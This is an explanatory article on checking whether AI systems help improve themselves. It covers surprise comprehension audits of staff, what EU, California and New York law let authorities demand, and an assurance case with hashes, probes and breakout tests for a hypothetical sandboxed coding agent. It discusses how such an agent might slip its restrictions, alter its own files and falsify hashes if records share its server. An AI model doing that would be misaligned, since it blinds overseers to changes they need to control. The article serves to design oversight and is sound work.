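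A voluntary standard called AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for an evaluator's independence and its access to a company's AI systems, data and documents. It does not require access to the development process, the underlying code or the people who do the work. An evaluator could meet the standard and still learn very little about whether a company's models are helping to build their successors.

In October, Bodkin and colleagues proposed testing whether staff understand the research that AI does for them. The Beijing red line requires human approval, and they argue that approving AI-written work without understanding it is meaningless. Anthropic reported that by August, Claude "led" 26% of its research and development work, meaning that Claude did most of a task from a general request while a person supervised it, corrected its course and approved the result. The person can do all of this without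 knowing how the result works.

A comprehension audit would go like this:

1. The auditors pick a piece of work, such as a change to how the company trains its models, and study its code, experiments and records without telling the people responsible.
2. They call a meeting at short notice, so that nobody has time to learn the material for the occasion.
3. For up to about 90 minutes, the staff explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display files, but not to answer questions.
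4. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a fail. For every important question, at least one person must have an adequate answer.

The staff would need to thoroughly understand the design, the code and the decisions behind them. They would not have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry can do that well. If they failed, the company would have to stop releasing anything that depends on the work, even internally, until the team had fixed the gap. A unit that failed repeatedly would lose its authority to release systems. Staff could appeal, and a bad result would not count against them in performance reviews.

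Outside audits could catch a form of self-improvement that permissions don't prevent, in which an engineer carries out an agent's suggestion for training the next model. The engineer would have to explain why the team chose a particular setting and what else it tried, rather than just saying that the agent suggested it.

An engineer who had studied the agent's suggestion carefully would pass an audit, even though the agent had improved its successor. The audits can support a claim that people understand and control the research, but not a claim that AI isn't doing it.

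The chance that random audits catch a problem also depends on how common it is. If a quarter of a company's projects would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one that does. If only 5% would fail, the auditors need 90 audits for the same chance, and 17 would miss the problem 42% of the time. Bodkin and colleagues suggest choosing some projects by warning signs, such as large changes with few human comments. Their evidence that people's understanding of the code is slipping comes from leading open-source AI projects, where code output has risen while human review comments per line have fallen. This evidence is indirect, because a reviewer can understand code without commenting on it.

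The auditors would need about as much expertise as the researchers they question, and many people with that expertise already work for the AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have both committed to letting outside auditors work inside their companies with meaningful access, which would make a trial audit possible.

### What the law lets authorities demand

Companies have agreed to all of these audits voluntarily. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and other information it needs to judge whether a developer is complying. If that isn't enough, or if it suspects a large-scale risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can ask for access to the source code. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

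But the Act mainly regulates products. It exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and its introductory text says that purely internal use generally does not count as putting a model on the market. The Commission may therefore have no authority over a model that a company uses only to design its successor, although that is probably the model an inspector would most want to see. The Act requires that people who oversee "high-risk" systems be able to understand them, but this applies to uses such as hiring. Bodkin and colleagues also note that the Act leaves unclear how much these people must understand.

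California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers internal use more directly. Large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also publish a safety framework and describe the role of outside evaluators. They may redact trade secrets, but must explain what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The law does not require an independent audit or give the state the right to test a model.

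New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so the state can't demand anything under it yet. The act is broadly similar to California's law, but developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them.

Both states define a frontier model as one whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer. The main duties may not apply to those models unless later training, which the laws also count, takes them over the limit. None of the three laws requires a company to show that its systems cannot improve themselves, so an authority that wanted such evidence would have to look for it in documents the company wrote for another purpose.

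### How an assurance case works

A company could provide the evidence in an assurance case, an argument that breaks a safety claim into parts and ties each part to evidence. Safety engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and railways. Anthropic's August report partly takes this form. Its section on misalignment has eight numbered claims, including one that the company has considered the right threats, and several of the claims are divided further.

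Breaking the argument into separate claims lets a reviewer accept some and reject others. METR picked out five claims from Anthropic's February argument and graded the quality of each claim's reasoning and, where relevant, its supporting information. It agreed with four but was uncertain whether the model's inability to fully automate research was *sufficient* to consider the risk low. That uncertainty concerned a step in the reasoning, so better test results would not have resolved it.

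Anthropic's was an argument from inability, which needs three things to hold:

- **Necessity:** the system could not cause the harm without a certain ability.
- **Absence:** the system lacks that ability, even when skilled people try hard to draw it out.
- **Margin:** it will still lack the ability when someone next checks, despite better tools and scaffolds.

METR found that AI could speed up research dangerously without replacing a researcher, that the survey could not show that the ability was absent, and that the survey's lowest answer allowed for a nearly 50% chance that the model would have the ability within three months.

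An argument from inability fails for the hypothetical coding agent. Its saved notes and script have already raised its score by eight points, so it can improve itself when it has somewhere to save things. To make it unable to do so, the company has to take away the places where it can save things. The company makes the scaffold and weights read-only, restores the same starting files before every task, and moves the agent to an isolated server.

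### A short case for the coding agent

*Top claim: For 30 days from installation, working without human help on one server with eight AI chips and no internet connection, this agent does not raise its success rate on fresh bug-fixing tasks by more than five percentage points, with equal computing per task.*

| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Scaffold edits: the agent runs the same code and instructions throughout | A separate machine records the scaffold's hash at every start. Testers who use the agent's account fail to edit the files, and every attempt appears in the log |
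| Tools and memory: nothing the agent saves outlasts a task | The hash of the starting files is the same before every task |
| Training data: nobody trains the agent on its own output | The agent's account can't start training jobs. A current probe on each chip finds no training, and keeps detecting the disguised training that inspectors run as a test |
| Weight changes: the weights stay the same | The hash of all the weights, including any adapters, matches for every response |
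| Completeness: nothing else that affects the score changes | Inspectors list everything the server loads, and test the agent on 2,000 fresh tasks on the first day and another 2,000 on the last |

If all five sub-claims are true, the agent on day 30 is the same as the agent on day 1, so it cannot have become better at the same kind of task. It may still build a tool during a task and use it there, but it could also do that on day 1, so both scores include the benefit.

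The score test is another way to check the argument. Suppose the agent fixes 40% of the bugs on the first day and 41% on the last. The inspectors can say with 95% confidence that its true success rate rose by no more than about 3.6 points. If it instead fixed 47% on the last day and every hash still matched, they should suspect that their list had missed something, such as a cache of earlier answers or an easier set of tasks.

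The weakest part of the case is the assumption that the agent cannot get around its restrictions. This is also an argument from inability, though a much narrower one than the claim that the agent cannot improve itself. The evidence is a series of failed attempts, and even 300 failures in a row would be consistent with a success rate of about 1% per attempt. Testers can make each failure stronger evidence by telling the agent to break out, giving it the source code of the controls and letting it work for much longer than it would on a normal task.

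They can also make a breach harder to hide. Suppose the agent has a 5% chance of getting past the restrictions during the month, and the records then have a 10% chance of failing to reveal it. If the two are independent, the chance of an unnoticed breach is 0.5%. But if the records are on the same server as the agent, one flaw in the server's operating system might let the agent both change its own files and falsify the hashes, and the chance could be close to 5%. The hashes and logs therefore belong on a machine that the agent can't control, and the probes should send their readings to a third machine.

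Any of these events would void the case:

- The company installs a new model or adapter.
- Anyone changes the scaffold or instructions, even if the agent had no part in it.
- The agent gets another tool, permission or network connection, or storage that outlasts a task.
- The company gives it more computing, or lets several copies work together.
- Someone gets past the same controls elsewhere, or a blocked attempt fails to appear in the log.
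- The 30 days end.

The server can enforce some of these conditions by not starting if any hash differs from the list in the case. It can't detect that someone has broken the same controls at another company, so the case should name someone to watch for such news, with the authority to withdraw the case.

An outside auditor could publish nearly all of this evidence. Hashes, test scores and counts of failed attempts would hardly help a competitor, whereas the data METR needed to judge Anthropic's pace of research was among the company's most valuable secrets. The case is easy to publish because its claim is narrow and doesn't cover research on successors. The claim would remain true even if the company trained its next model on the agent's bug fixes.

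The company would also have to renew the case often, at least once a week if its engineers update the scaffold weekly. Each new case needs fresh attempts to break the controls and another 4,000 test tasks. Most of that work can run automatically, but an auditor would still have to check whether the new version gave the agent a route missing from the old list.
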